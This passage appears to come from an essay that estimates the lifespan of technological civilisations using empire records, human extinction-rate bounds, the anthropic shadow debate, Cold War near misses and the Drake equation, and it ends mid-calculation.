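People were able to rebuild even after severe breakdowns. CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019) quotes Kemp on the fall of the Egyptian Old Kingdom, when, according to an account from 2120 BCE, all of Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and people ate their own children. Arbesman's table lists a second Egyptian empire beginning about 2000 BCE and a third about 1500 BCE. In the American south-west, Pueblo maize farmers went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population and harvests fell and violence rose. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) describes five such breaks over eight centuries as shifts to new beliefs, social practices, art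 and architecture. Some people may have gained from collapse. Resilience reports an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the maximum possible, so many Romans had little to lose when the state fell.

The dates are unreliable. Arbesman's table gives Rome 400 years from about the year 0 and the Byzantine Empire 350 years from 395, while Ciliberti's list gives each just over a thousand. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's table and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Kemp leaves it out because experts cannot agree on its dates or on whether it was one state. Including Elam raises the mean in Arbesman's table by about 20 years, since the other forty empires average about 200. Kemp also notes that the collapse of the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, usually dated to 1177 BCE, took decades.

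Every list also favours states that left good records. Taagepera's empires are mostly Eurasian. Kemp added 22 states from specialist works, mainly on China and Korea, and excluded 30 for uncertain dates or doubtful statehood, among them the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Venice. The effect on the average lifetime is hard to judge. Brief states that left no archives are missing, which makes typical lifetimes look longer than they were. But Kemp's list also lacks Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's, which makes lifetimes look shorter.

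### A world of many states

Readers of Shermer's column immediately raised a more basic objection, that a technological civilisation contains many states. One pointed out that L concerns societies with radio, of which we know only our own. Another argued that later civilisations inherit radio from earlier ones, so the end of one society does not end the period that L measures.

Shermer (2022), in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, calls this objection cogent but does not accept it. He replies that a specific political body, not civilisation in the abstract, starts and funds the search for extraterrestrials, and that if that body dies, contact will not happen, whatever everyone else is doing. The history of spaceflight counts against him. The Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik and Gagarin, ended in 1991 at the age of 69. Russia took over its space station, and people have kept flying in space.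 A tally of states would record an ending in 1991, but none of the lifespans this question concerns ended then.

Applying Arbesman's rate to the modern world shows how much depends on the links between states. If each of nearly 200 countries faced a yearly risk of 1 in 220, almost one would end each year on average, and each would have a 37 per cent chance of ending within a century. The chance that all of them would end in the same century would be practically nil if their fates were independent, but 37 per cent if they always ended together.

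The modern record does not fit the borrowed rate well. Since 1945 only a few countries, such as South Vietnam and East Germany, have lost their independence for good. Coups and revolutions have been far more common, so counting changes of regime improves the fit, but of the ways a state can end, these matter least here.

Kemp thinks the links between today's societies are the real danger. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. In the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, he says he dropped the word "civilisation" because it is rulers' propaganda. He writes instead of "Goliaths", societies built on the domination of citizens by the state and of the poor by the rich. He argues that past collapses often left ordinary people better off, but that the collapse of today's connected and unequal world could be the worst yet. Tangermann reports in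 *Rude Awakening* that Kemp believes nobody can predict when doomsday will come, but that self-termination is the most likely outcome.

His reasons deserve to be taken seriously. When a Bronze Age palace fell, people could walk away and grow food elsewhere, while few city-dwellers today could feed themselves. A society that covers the planet has no outsiders to take over its territory or lend it grain. Resilience summarises an argument by Kemp and his colleagues that the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic spread because countries are so connected, and that instability in a superpower might spread in the same way. Both shocks did cross the world within months, but neither ended a technological civilisation, and nor did the end of the Soviet Union. Trade also lets a country whose harvest fails buy food from one with a good harvest. Connection probably makes small failures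 easier to survive and very large ones worse. We can't learn how those effects balance from a record of separate societies. That record therefore supports Kemp's concern about the causes of collapse, such as inequality, better than it supports "most likely".

Scheffer likewise says that we cannot expect modern societies to be immune to the forces that destabilised earlier ones. This is fair, but the same forces could end modern societies at a different rate. None of the 324 states in his study had nuclear weapons, so its data include no states ended by them.

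### What the survival of *Homo sapiens* rules out

Species provide a much longer record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) examines how likely humans are to die out in a given year from natural causes alone. Nobody can measure this directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. Adding up the known hazards, such as asteroids and eruptions, would leave out unknown ones, but how long humans have survived reflects both.

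Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction rate, μ, because fossil studies of many groups of animals fit that assumption. The probability of surviving for t years is then exp(−μt), the same formula that gave the likelihood of humanity's eighty years, with μ in place of 1/τ. It limits the rate much more tightly here because t is 200,000, the approximate age of fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would have given our ancestors a chance of exp(−20), or about two in a billion, of surviving that long.

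To turn this into an upper bound, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the rate at which the likelihood falls to a chosen fraction of its value at a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year. For a fraction of one-tenth, μt must equal 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Dividing 2.3 by 200,000 years gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 87,000. For a fraction of one in a million, μt must be 13.8, and the yearly risk is roughly 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

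| Record of survival | Length | Risk probably below | Risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

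These are upper limits, and the true rate might be far below any of them. The bound of 1 in 87,000 per year puts the chance of natural extinction over a century at no more than about 0.1 per cent.

The last row needs more care than the others because our record depends on whether we count the genus or its species. The genus has lasted for two million years because at least one branch of it always survived, but most of its species are extinct, including *Homo erectus*, which lasted over 1.7 million years, and *Homo habilis*, which lasted about 700,000.

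### Checking the bound against other animals

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then compared their bounds with the fates of other species. Palaeontologists express extinction rates as extinctions per million species-years. One fossil-based estimate for mammals is as high as 1.8, which means a typical species has a yearly extinction risk of 1.8 in a million and an expected lifetime of about 560,000 years. Another, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4, which gives an expected lifetime of 2.5 million years. Methods that use the DNA of living species give rates as low as 0.023, though other biologists have criticised these methods.

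Hominin species, the group that includes modern humans and their extinct relatives, typically lasted a little less time than other mammal species. The median hominin species appears in the fossil record for about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in that record. Modern humans probably drove some of these species to extinction, so the figures do not reflect natural causes alone.

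All these rates are well below the 1 in 87,000 bound, as they should be if the bound is sound. However, the highest mammal rate is about one and a half times the tightest bound in the table, which is based on the whole genus. That is a reason to prefer the bounds for *Homo sapiens* alone, although humans may be safer than most mammals because they live nearly everywhere, eat almost anything and are very numerous.

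The frequency of natural disasters gives another check. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in six million years. Volcanic outpourings on the scale of those linked to mass extinctions come roughly once in 20 to 30 million years, and the fossil record has 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. The exception is smaller supereruptions, which eject more than a thousand cubic kilometres of rock. A recent estimate has them every 17,000 years, more often than the 1 in 87,000 bound would allow if each one killed everybody. Evidently they don't, since the largest eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

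### Could luck explain the long record?

Someone might object that a species can calculate its extinction rate only after surviving long enough to invent science, for which our ancestors may have needed 200,000 years. Every species that does the calculation would then find a long record behind it, however dangerous its past. This observation selection effect is related to what Ćirković and his colleagues call the anthropic shadow.

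Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this selection effect could distort their result. They supposed that a species must reach some threshold, such as language or science, before it can study its own past, and calculated how likely our record is given that someone reached it. In the simplest version, the chance of reaching the threshold is the same each year. The 1 in 87,000 bound then weakens only to about 1 in 50,000, even if reaching the threshold takes billions of years on average.

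The distortion is limited because species that reach a threshold despite a high extinction risk tend to reach it early. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 and the threshold took a million years to reach on average, almost every species would die out first. The few that reached it would typically do so within about their first thousand years, since few would survive much longer. Our history is far longer than that, so a risk that high remains very unlikely.

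This reply fails if nobody can pass the threshold early. If science always takes 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of our record count as evidence, and the bound weakens to about 1 in 2,200. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed schedule implausible. It treats early science as impossible, and under a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving those 195,000 years would have been less than one in a hundred million. They also point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

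Art is some distance from science, though. Farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the climate had delayed it everywhere. The timing of such developments may therefore have been less random than in the main models. In that case, the comparison with other species is more reassuring than the models, because *Homo erectus* and the extinct mammals did not have to survive for us to study them.

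### Why the bound leaves out technology

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. This is because, when the hazard rate varies, the probability of survival depends on its average over the whole period, so the record limits that average but not the rate in any particular century.

Suppose that the risk of extinction was zero until 1945 and has been 1 per cent a year since then. Over 200,000 years, the average yearly risk is

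(80 × 0.01)/200,000 = 0.000004, or 1 in 250,000

That is well within the bound of 1 in 87,000, so the record of the species is compatible with a modern risk hundreds of times as high as the bound. To estimate the new danger, we would have to rely on the eighty years.

The paper gives a rough idea of its size. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the lower of those odds gives a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times the loosest natural bound. This can't serve as a yearly average, because it relies on Kennedy's guess about the worst year of the Cold War and on an assumed extinction rate of one war in a thousand. But the risk in an ordinary year could be four times lower and still match the loosest bound.

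Some dangers are partly natural. A new disease that might once have killed a single isolated community could now spread by plane. If someone claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping out humanity, the bounds imply that modern conditions have raised the danger at least 14-fold, or 870-fold on the tightest bound. The species record is useful here because it shows how large a change the claimant has to explain.

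### Which group should we choose?

The table turns each group's record into a rate, assuming that the rate is constant. The lifetime for hominins comes from their corrected median.

| Group | Source | Yearly rate | Expected lifetime | Chance of another century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 ancient empires | Discover | 1 in 220 | 220 years | 63% |
| 168 empires | Ciliberti | 1 in 298 | 298 years | 71% |
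| 60 civilisations | Shermer | 1 in 421 | 421 years | 79% |
| *Homo sapiens*, natural causes | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | below 1 in 87,000 | above 87,000 years | above 99.8% |
| Mammals, highest fossil rate | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 1 in 560,000 | 560,000 years | 99.98% |
| Hominin species | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4 million years | 99.99% |
| Mammals, last 66 million years | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 1 in 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 99.996% |

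The expected lifetimes differ by a factor of more than 11,000. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, and the data do not show which group to use. We are, for example, a society with a government and taxes, a species of mammal, and the only known users of nuclear weapons.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The first three rows show how long a particular government or ruling order lasts, and the others show how long a species lasts. Neither tells us how long a technological civilisation lasts, since one can survive the end of many governments and can end without killing everyone.

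Choosing a group more like us leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a rate. We could narrow the group to the 59 empires in Kemp's data set that each exceeded a million square kilometres, or further to states with nuclear weapons, of which one, the Soviet Union, has ended. If we keep narrowing, the group eventually contains only our own civilisation, which has not ended.

Borrowing a rate is justified when the same causes are still at work, which we can judge separately for each cause. Asteroids strike as often as they did in the Stone Age, so the natural extinction rate still applies almost unchanged, though it may be too high if people learn to deflect asteroids. Conquest by neighbours ended most of the simulated states, but its rate applies to individual countries and not to the world. Inequality and environmental damage persist, but nobody has measured how often they bring down a society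 of eight billion people joined by trade. No group of past states or species provides a rate for nuclear war or an engineered disease.

When separate causes each have a small yearly risk, the total is close to their sum:

total hazard = natural disasters + breakdown from within + new technology

We know the first term best, and it is tiny, at less than 1 in 87,000 a year. If the second were as high as the 1 in 730 left after removing annexations, it would be more than a hundred times as large. The sum therefore depends almost entirely on the two terms with the poorest evidence, and the good survival record of mammals is little reassurance because it can only make a negligible term smaller.

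Humanity's own eighty years are weak evidence about which group we belong to. Someone might start by thinking our civilisation is equally likely to face the empires' rate of 1 in 220 a year or a mammal's rate of about one in a million. The chance of lasting eighty years is 70 per cent at the first rate and nearly 100 per cent at the second, so surviving that long lowers the probability of the empires' rate only from 50 per cent to 41. The civilisation would have to last about 650 years to bring it down to 5 per cent.

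## Does seeing only survivors hide the danger?

Survivorship bias is the error of treating survivors as typical of the whole group. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet protects the heart. He finds ten people aged 100 who follow the diet, and none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about whether the diet protects the heart, because anyone who had a fatal heart attack would be dead, and he could have found ten such people even if the diet were harmful. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth, and all ten had reached 100 on the diet, their survival would be good evidence for it.

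When we used humanity's eighty years to argue for a low hazard rate, we treated civilisation like the people picked in their youth, as if someone had chosen it in 1945 and waited to see what happened. But if everyone had died in 1962, nobody would be here to ask about its survival, so our position looks more like that of the centenarians.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to count them

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) used a small model to show how seeing only survivors might distort our view of natural disasters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed it further. In the model, a catastrophe happens during a given period with probability P. If it happens, observers survive with probability Q.

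Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, so P = 0.5, and that humans would have one chance in ten of surviving it, so Q = 0.1. Imagine 2,000 planets like ours. On 1,000 of them nothing erupts and everyone lives. On the other 1,000 the volcano erupts, and people survive on only 100. That leaves 1,100 planets with people on them, of which 100 have an eruption in their past:

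P(eruption in the past, given observers) = PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11

Survivors therefore find an eruption in their past about 9 per cent of the time, although the true chance was 50 per cent. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the true chance to the observed one, here 5.5, the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If an event always kills everyone, no living observer will find one in their past, however common such events are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historically based estimates of how likely such events are. The histories that nobody could have observed lie in what they call the anthropic shadow.

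They think the shadow matters only for events that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, that we understand poorly, and whose frequency we estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts, giant eruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares all qualify to some degree. For example, we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that struck within the last million years, because the impact would have prevented our evolution. But some evidence does not depend on our ancestors having survived. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly and count exploding stars in other galaxies. Ćirković also mentions the star Tau Ceti, which may have ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun has, despite being about twice as old.

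The dispute also affects arguments about the safety of particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. One fear was vacuum decay, in which a collision would tip empty space into a different state that would destroy the Earth and keep spreading. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed an Earth on which this had happened, so the Earth's survival does not show that colliders are safe. They prefer a calculation that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published in 2005. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed late, Tegmark and Bostrom put the rate in our galaxy below one in a billion years.

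### Two effects that cancel

Thomas, who wrote his paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts the arithmetic of the 2,000 planets but thinks it answers the wrong question. The calculation gives the record survivors should expect if they already know P is one half, but real survivors know their record and want to work out P.

Suppose geologists have a record of eleven million-year periods, with one great eruption in it. People are still alive, and each eruption had a one-in-ten chance of sparing humanity, as before. Should the geologists believe that eruptions happen in one period out of eleven, as in the record, or in one out of two, which is 5.5 times as often?

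Thomas's argument has three steps. The first is that long survival is evidence of a low rate of eruptions. If eruptions come in half of all periods, the chance of surviving one period is 0.55, and the chance of surviving eleven is 0.55¹¹, or about 1 in 720. If they come in one period out of eleven, the chance of surviving all eleven is 39 per cent. Survival alone therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1.

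Ćirković and colleagues found that survivors' records understate the true rate of eruptions, because most planets with many eruptions have lost their people. If the true rate is one in two, survivors should expect about one eruption in eleven periods, which is what the geologists found. If the true rate is one in eleven, survivors should expect only about 0.1 eruptions on average over the same time. Given survival, finding one eruption therefore favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1.

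The last step is to multiply the two. The lower rate comes out ahead by 72 to 1.

| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | Lower, 280 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | Higher, 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | Lower, 72 to 1 |
| For comparison, one head in eleven tosses of a biased coin | 0.54% | 39% | Lower, 72 to 1 |

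The geologists end up exactly where they would if they had tossed a biased coin eleven times, got one head, and had nothing to fear from the result. The algebra shows why. With k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived,

P(record and survival, given P) ∝ Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

Everything before the multiplication sign is the formula for coin tosses. The factor Qᵏ is the chance that people live through k eruptions. It does not depend on P, so it does not change how likely one value of P is relative to another.

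Thomas argues that the case for a shadow takes survival for granted and so leaves out the evidence that survival provides. He compares this to a doctor who sees a negative test and forgets how likely the patient was to be ill beforehand. Ćirković and colleagues' general model, with a series of chances for disaster and an unknown death rate, supports his view. If there were four chances, two disasters and no extinction, then with uniform priors the average estimate for the chance of a disaster is one half, the same as the observed frequency. Surviving both disasters lowers our estimate of the death rate to 25 per cent but does not change our estimate of how often disasters happen.

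Thomas argues that a clean record can be evidence of a low rate even for events that nobody can survive. A woman who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide catches only large fish, so she learns nothing about small ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, people who have lasted a thousand generations were bound to find no eruptions that kill everyone in their record, but a high rate of such eruptions would have made it very unlikely that they lasted so long. Thomas concludes that they should be as confident that the rate is near zero as someone who has seen a coin land tails a thousand times in a row should be that it almost never lands heads.

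His argument also undoes the corrections that loosened the bound on natural extinction risk, because they assumed that humans would last long enough to invent science. He applies the same reasoning to vacuum decay. At 95 per cent confidence, Tegmark and Bostrom's method rules out an average wait for vacuum decay of less than 2.5 billion years, while counting survival since the Big Bang as ordinary evidence rules out anything under 4.5 billion.

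### What the cancellation assumes

Thomas needs to show that it makes no difference that we could not have observed our own extinction. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill could have looked through her telescope and found a dead Earth. Instead she sees that people are alive there and that eruptions have happened at a certain rate, which she takes as her estimate. Jack knows everything Jill knows, plus the fact that he is Jack, which is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another. Thomas argues that if Jill's conclusion is sound, Jack should share it.

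This reasoning assumes that the rate is steady and that the chance of surviving a disaster does not depend on how often disasters happen. Eruptions probably meet the second condition, but wars may not, because a hostile period could bring more crises and also make each one more dangerous. Q would then depend on P, and the two effects would no longer cancel exactly. The reasoning also assumes that the record is long and that nobody ruled out the true rate in advance. Eleven periods are enough to distinguish a rate of one in two from one in eleven, but not one in eleven from one in fifteen.

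The most disputed assumption is about what Jack knows before he looks. Thomas has him start as an ordinary person who does not yet know the rate. Some philosophers would have him start without knowing who he is, as though he might have been anyone who ever lived. Learning that he is Jack would then favour worlds with fewer people, as in the doomsday argument, and change the estimate. Thomas thinks we should not have to settle this question before reasoning about chance in the ordinary way, just as we do not ask whether heads would lead to more people being born before we toss a coin.

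Jack must also be able to treat his generation as one that might not have existed. Brewer and colleagues compare their method to running a computer simulation in which living beings may or may not arise. The program picks one of these beings at random and reports its details, or reports that there were none. Anyone who reads a living being's details learns something, because there might have been none.

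### Two thousand civilisations

Eruptions illustrate the argument well, but we want to know a civilisation's hazard rate. Suppose a galaxy has 1,000 safer civilisations with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and 1,000 riskier ones with a hazard of 2 per cent. After eighty years, about 923 of the safer ones remain (1,000 × exp(−0.08)) and about 202 of the riskier ones (1,000 × exp(−1.6)). If all we know about our civilisation is that it has lasted eighty years, the chance that it is one of the safer ones is 923/1,125, or 82 per cent. This is hard to dispute, because both kinds exist in this example and we are only counting them.

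The disagreement starts when all civilisations are of one kind. Suppose a coin toss long ago decided whether every civilisation in the galaxy would be safer or every one would be riskier. In either case, 1,000 civilisations began eighty years ago, with equal and steady populations. Are we in the safer galaxy or the riskier one?

Thomas's reasoning again gives the safer galaxy a probability of 82 per cent. Our civilisation had a 92 per cent chance of getting this far in the safer galaxy and a 20 per cent chance in the riskier one, so our survival favours the safer galaxy by 4.6 to 1. The self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with more people in our position, leads to the same probability.

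Someone who believes in the shadow says that we learn nothing from our survival. Out of 1,000 civilisations, some were bound to reach their eightieth year in either galaxy, and anyone alive in that year will find that their own civilisation has survived. On this view, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

The two sides disagree about which people we should compare ourselves with. To get 50 per cent, we have to compare ourselves only with people living in a civilisation's eightieth year, which leaves out everyone whose civilisation ended sooner. Other comparison groups give different answers.

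| Whom we might have been | Chance that we are in the safer galaxy | Chance of another century |
|---|---|---|
| Ourselves, in a civilisation that might have ended (Thomas) | 82% | 77% |
| Anyone who has lived in these civilisations so far | 70% | 68% |
| Anyone alive in a civilisation's eightieth year | 50% | 52% |
| Anyone who will ever live in these civilisations | 19% | 28% |

The last row is the doomsday argument again. Brewer and colleagues' method leads to the same argument if it counts people not yet born as observers. Under that method, survival favours the safer galaxy by 4.6 to 1. But the riskier civilisations last only a twentieth as long on average, which favours the riskier galaxy by 20 to 1 and outweighs the evidence from survival.

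The 50 per cent answer assumes that there are many civilisations, so at least one was bound to get this far. The table doesn't show this assumption. If ours is the only civilisation, the chance that anyone would be alive in year eighty was either 92 per cent or 20 per cent, and the answer goes back to 82 per cent. Since we know of no other civilisations, the claim that we can learn nothing from our survival rests on a large assumption about the rest of the universe.

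We can also test the answers with a bet. If we repeated the coin toss many times and offered every civilisation that reaches eighty an even bet that it lives in a safer galaxy, 82 per cent of those that accepted would win. A defender of the 50 per cent answer can reply that we should count galaxies, only half of which contain winners. But a government assessing the danger to its people needs advice that is right for most governments in its position, so counting civilisations seems the better test for this purpose.

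### What the Cold War record can tell us

Seeing only survivors hides a disaster only if it would have left nobody to look back on it. Most nuclear wars would have left many people alive, so the world's escape from nuclear war is some evidence about the risk, although people often say it proves nothing because we would not be here to discuss it otherwise.

Suppose, pessimistically, that one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone. At von Hoerner's rate of 1.5 per cent a year, an outsider would expect eighty years without a nuclear war 30 per cent of the time. Now take the most extreme view of the shadow, on which human survival counts for nothing. The nine wars in ten that leave survivors still count, so the chance of seeing no war is

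exp(−0.9 × 0.015 × 80) = 34%

The two figures are close. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, the outsider's figure is 1.8 per cent and the survivor's is 2.7 per cent, so either observer could reject that rate. Most of the evidence from the long nuclear peace therefore holds whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow.

Seeing only survivors partly hides wars that kill many people but not everyone, at least for those who think of themselves as random people. If a war had an even chance of happening and would have permanently reduced the population by a quarter, a person picked at random afterwards would have a 43 per cent chance of having it in their past, not 50 per cent. The same applies to a collapse of technology without extinction. The survivors could record what had happened, as Egyptians wrote about the famine after the Old Kingdom fell. But if few of them had the leisure or the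 science to ask how long technological civilisations last, the people who do ask would mostly come from worlds where no collapse had occurred.

Seeing only survivors barely distorts the record of smaller disasters. Since August 1945 no country has used a nuclear weapon in war, and no accident has destroyed a city with one. Either event would have left billions of witnesses, so the absence of both is ordinary evidence that the safeguards work to some extent and that leaders are reluctant to use the weapons. It is only indirect evidence about the largest wars, because a country might avoid small nuclear wars by threatening a total one.

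Near misses are harder to interpret because they are evidence both that dangerous moments are common and that people usually stop them in time. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into a live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

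The model with an unknown death rate shows how these two lessons combine. Treat each of the eighty years as a chance for one near miss, and let each near miss have an unknown chance of ending civilisation. With uniform priors on both, the estimated risk for next year is

(k + 1)/82 × 1/(k + 2)

where k is the number of near misses so far. With none, the risk is 0.6 per cent. With ten it is 1.1 per cent, and with forty it is 1.2 per cent. Ten near misses nearly double the estimate, but thirty more hardly change it, because every extra escape also makes each near miss look less deadly. The priors matter here as much as they did for Laplace's rule, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages.

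Counting incidents is therefore less informative than studying how close each one came to disaster. If Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis were right, we learn more about the danger from that one estimate than from a list of forty false alarms. Historians can test his estimate against orders, logs and witnesses' memories without relying on the fact that humanity survived. They still face other biases, such as secrecy and the pride of officials who claim credit for preventing disaster.

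The anthropic shadow could distort a count of near misses only slightly. If a third of crises led to war and a tenth of wars killed everyone, observers would survive 29 crises out of 30. With an even chance of a crisis in each period, the overconfidence parameter would be 1.02, compared with 5.5 in Ćirković's volcano example. Survivors would therefore understate the frequency of crises by less than 2 per cent, even before we apply Thomas's reply.

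### Could long luck hide a fragile world?

Alexey Turchin, writing with two anonymous co-authors, grants that the shadow does not shorten our natural future by much. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding and sterilising the planet in any 100 million years. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so it would have survived 45 such periods, at odds of 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 35 trillion. It would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years. If the period were 10 million years, the odds of surviving this long would be about 1 in 10¹³⁵, but the expected future would shrink only tenfold.

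Turchin worries that a planet with such a history may be easy to destroy. He compares it to an overinflated balloon, which might last a little longer if left alone but bursts at the touch of a pin. He calls this anthropic fragility, and says it requires that some pressure has built up over time, that disaster follows if the pressure passes a threshold, that human actions can push it past that threshold, and that nobody knows where the threshold is. Asteroids do not qualify, because people can do little to make a large impact more likely. A bomber that has landed full of holes doesn't either, because its danger is over, but one still in the air with the same holes might break up if the pilot turned sharply.

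Turchin's main example is the climate. He cites a computer model in which a planet covered in water has a second fairly stable climate, a moist greenhouse with an average temperature of 57°C, compared with about 15°C on Earth today. There would be a tipping point somewhere between the two. Other scientists have taken comfort from the Cretaceous period, about 100 million years ago, when the Earth was much hotter and life flourished. Turchin objects that if a warm spell had ever pushed the planet past the tipping point, nobody would be here to study it, so the record cannot show how near that point is.

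If Thomas is right, the lucky history is a strong reason to doubt that the world is fragile. A planet with a 50 per cent risk every 100 million years had a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting this long, while one with the same risk spread over 4.5 billion years had a 1 in 2 chance. We could think the dangerous planet likely now only if we had favoured it by trillions to one beforehand.

Turchin accepts part of this. He agrees that if planets in some universes lasted twice as long as those in others, most observers would be in the safer universes. But he argues that every planet that can support life may face the same level of danger, just as the origin of life may have required extraordinary luck everywhere. If no safer kind of planet exists, our unlikely survival is not evidence that the danger is low. This reply is logically sound, but it needs evidence that all planets like ours are precarious.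 The Earth's history cannot provide that evidence, though studies of atmospheric physics might.

Surviving by luck does not always leave the survivor weaker. A house battered by fifty storms may be about to fall, but one that the storms happened to miss is as strong as it ever was. Whether the Earth resembles the battered house depends on the mechanism in each case, and Turchin's conditions account for this by requiring a pressure that builds up. For the climate, it is at least reasonable to look for such a pressure, since carbon dioxide is accumulating unusually fast.

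Turchin also lists nuclear war among the dangers that a long run of luck may have hidden, but the comparison is weaker there. Nuclear arsenals have existed for eighty years rather than billions, so surviving them took far less luck than surviving his reactor. The weak points would include faulty sensors, short warning times and officers who must decide within minutes. Engineers can test the sensors and investigators can reconstruct past false alarms, which could reveal much of the danger.

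## What does the absence of other visible civilisations add?

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?", meaning beings from other worlds. The galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun. If even one had produced a civilisation that spread from star to star, its settlers should have reached us long ago. The arguments from age, birth rank and past survival all rely on the history of our own civilisation. The absence of any visible sign of other civilisations is evidence about them, and many people have taken it as a sign that technological civilisations do not last.

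### Few arrivals or short stays

The formula that Frank Drake presented at Green Bank in 1961 shows why this conclusion does not follow directly. In full, it is

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

where N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect now. The table explains the other terms. The ranges come from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, who tried to set down how much scientists really know about each one.

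| Term | Meaning | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets for each such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of those planets on which life begins | almost 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Share of living planets that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
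| L | Average time they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion years |

The first six terms multiply to give a rate, the number of detectable civilisations that arise each year. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* therefore shortens the formula to

N = rate × L

The same relation holds in a hospital, where ten patients arriving each day and staying three days on average fill about thirty beds. A visitor who finds the wards empty cannot tell whether few patients arrive or whether they leave quickly. Similarly, the galaxy would hold ten civilisations at a time if one arose every thousand years and lasted ten thousand, or if one arose every million years and lasted ten million. An empty sky suggests that the product of L and the rate at which civilisations arise is small, so it limits L only if we know the rate from another source.

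N can also be less than one. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, imagines a galaxy in which a civilisation arises every ten million years and lasts two million. N is then 0.2, so the galaxy is inhabited a fifth of the time. Each civilisation would exist alone, although thousands might have come before it.

### A limit of 5,000 years

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, take the rate from an optimistic view of biology. They suppose that the galaxy has a million habitable planets like Earth, and that each can support life for about five billion years. A share f of these planets produces a technological civilisation, once each. The number of civilisations at any moment is then

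N = 1,000,000 × f × L/5,000,000,000 = f × L/5,000

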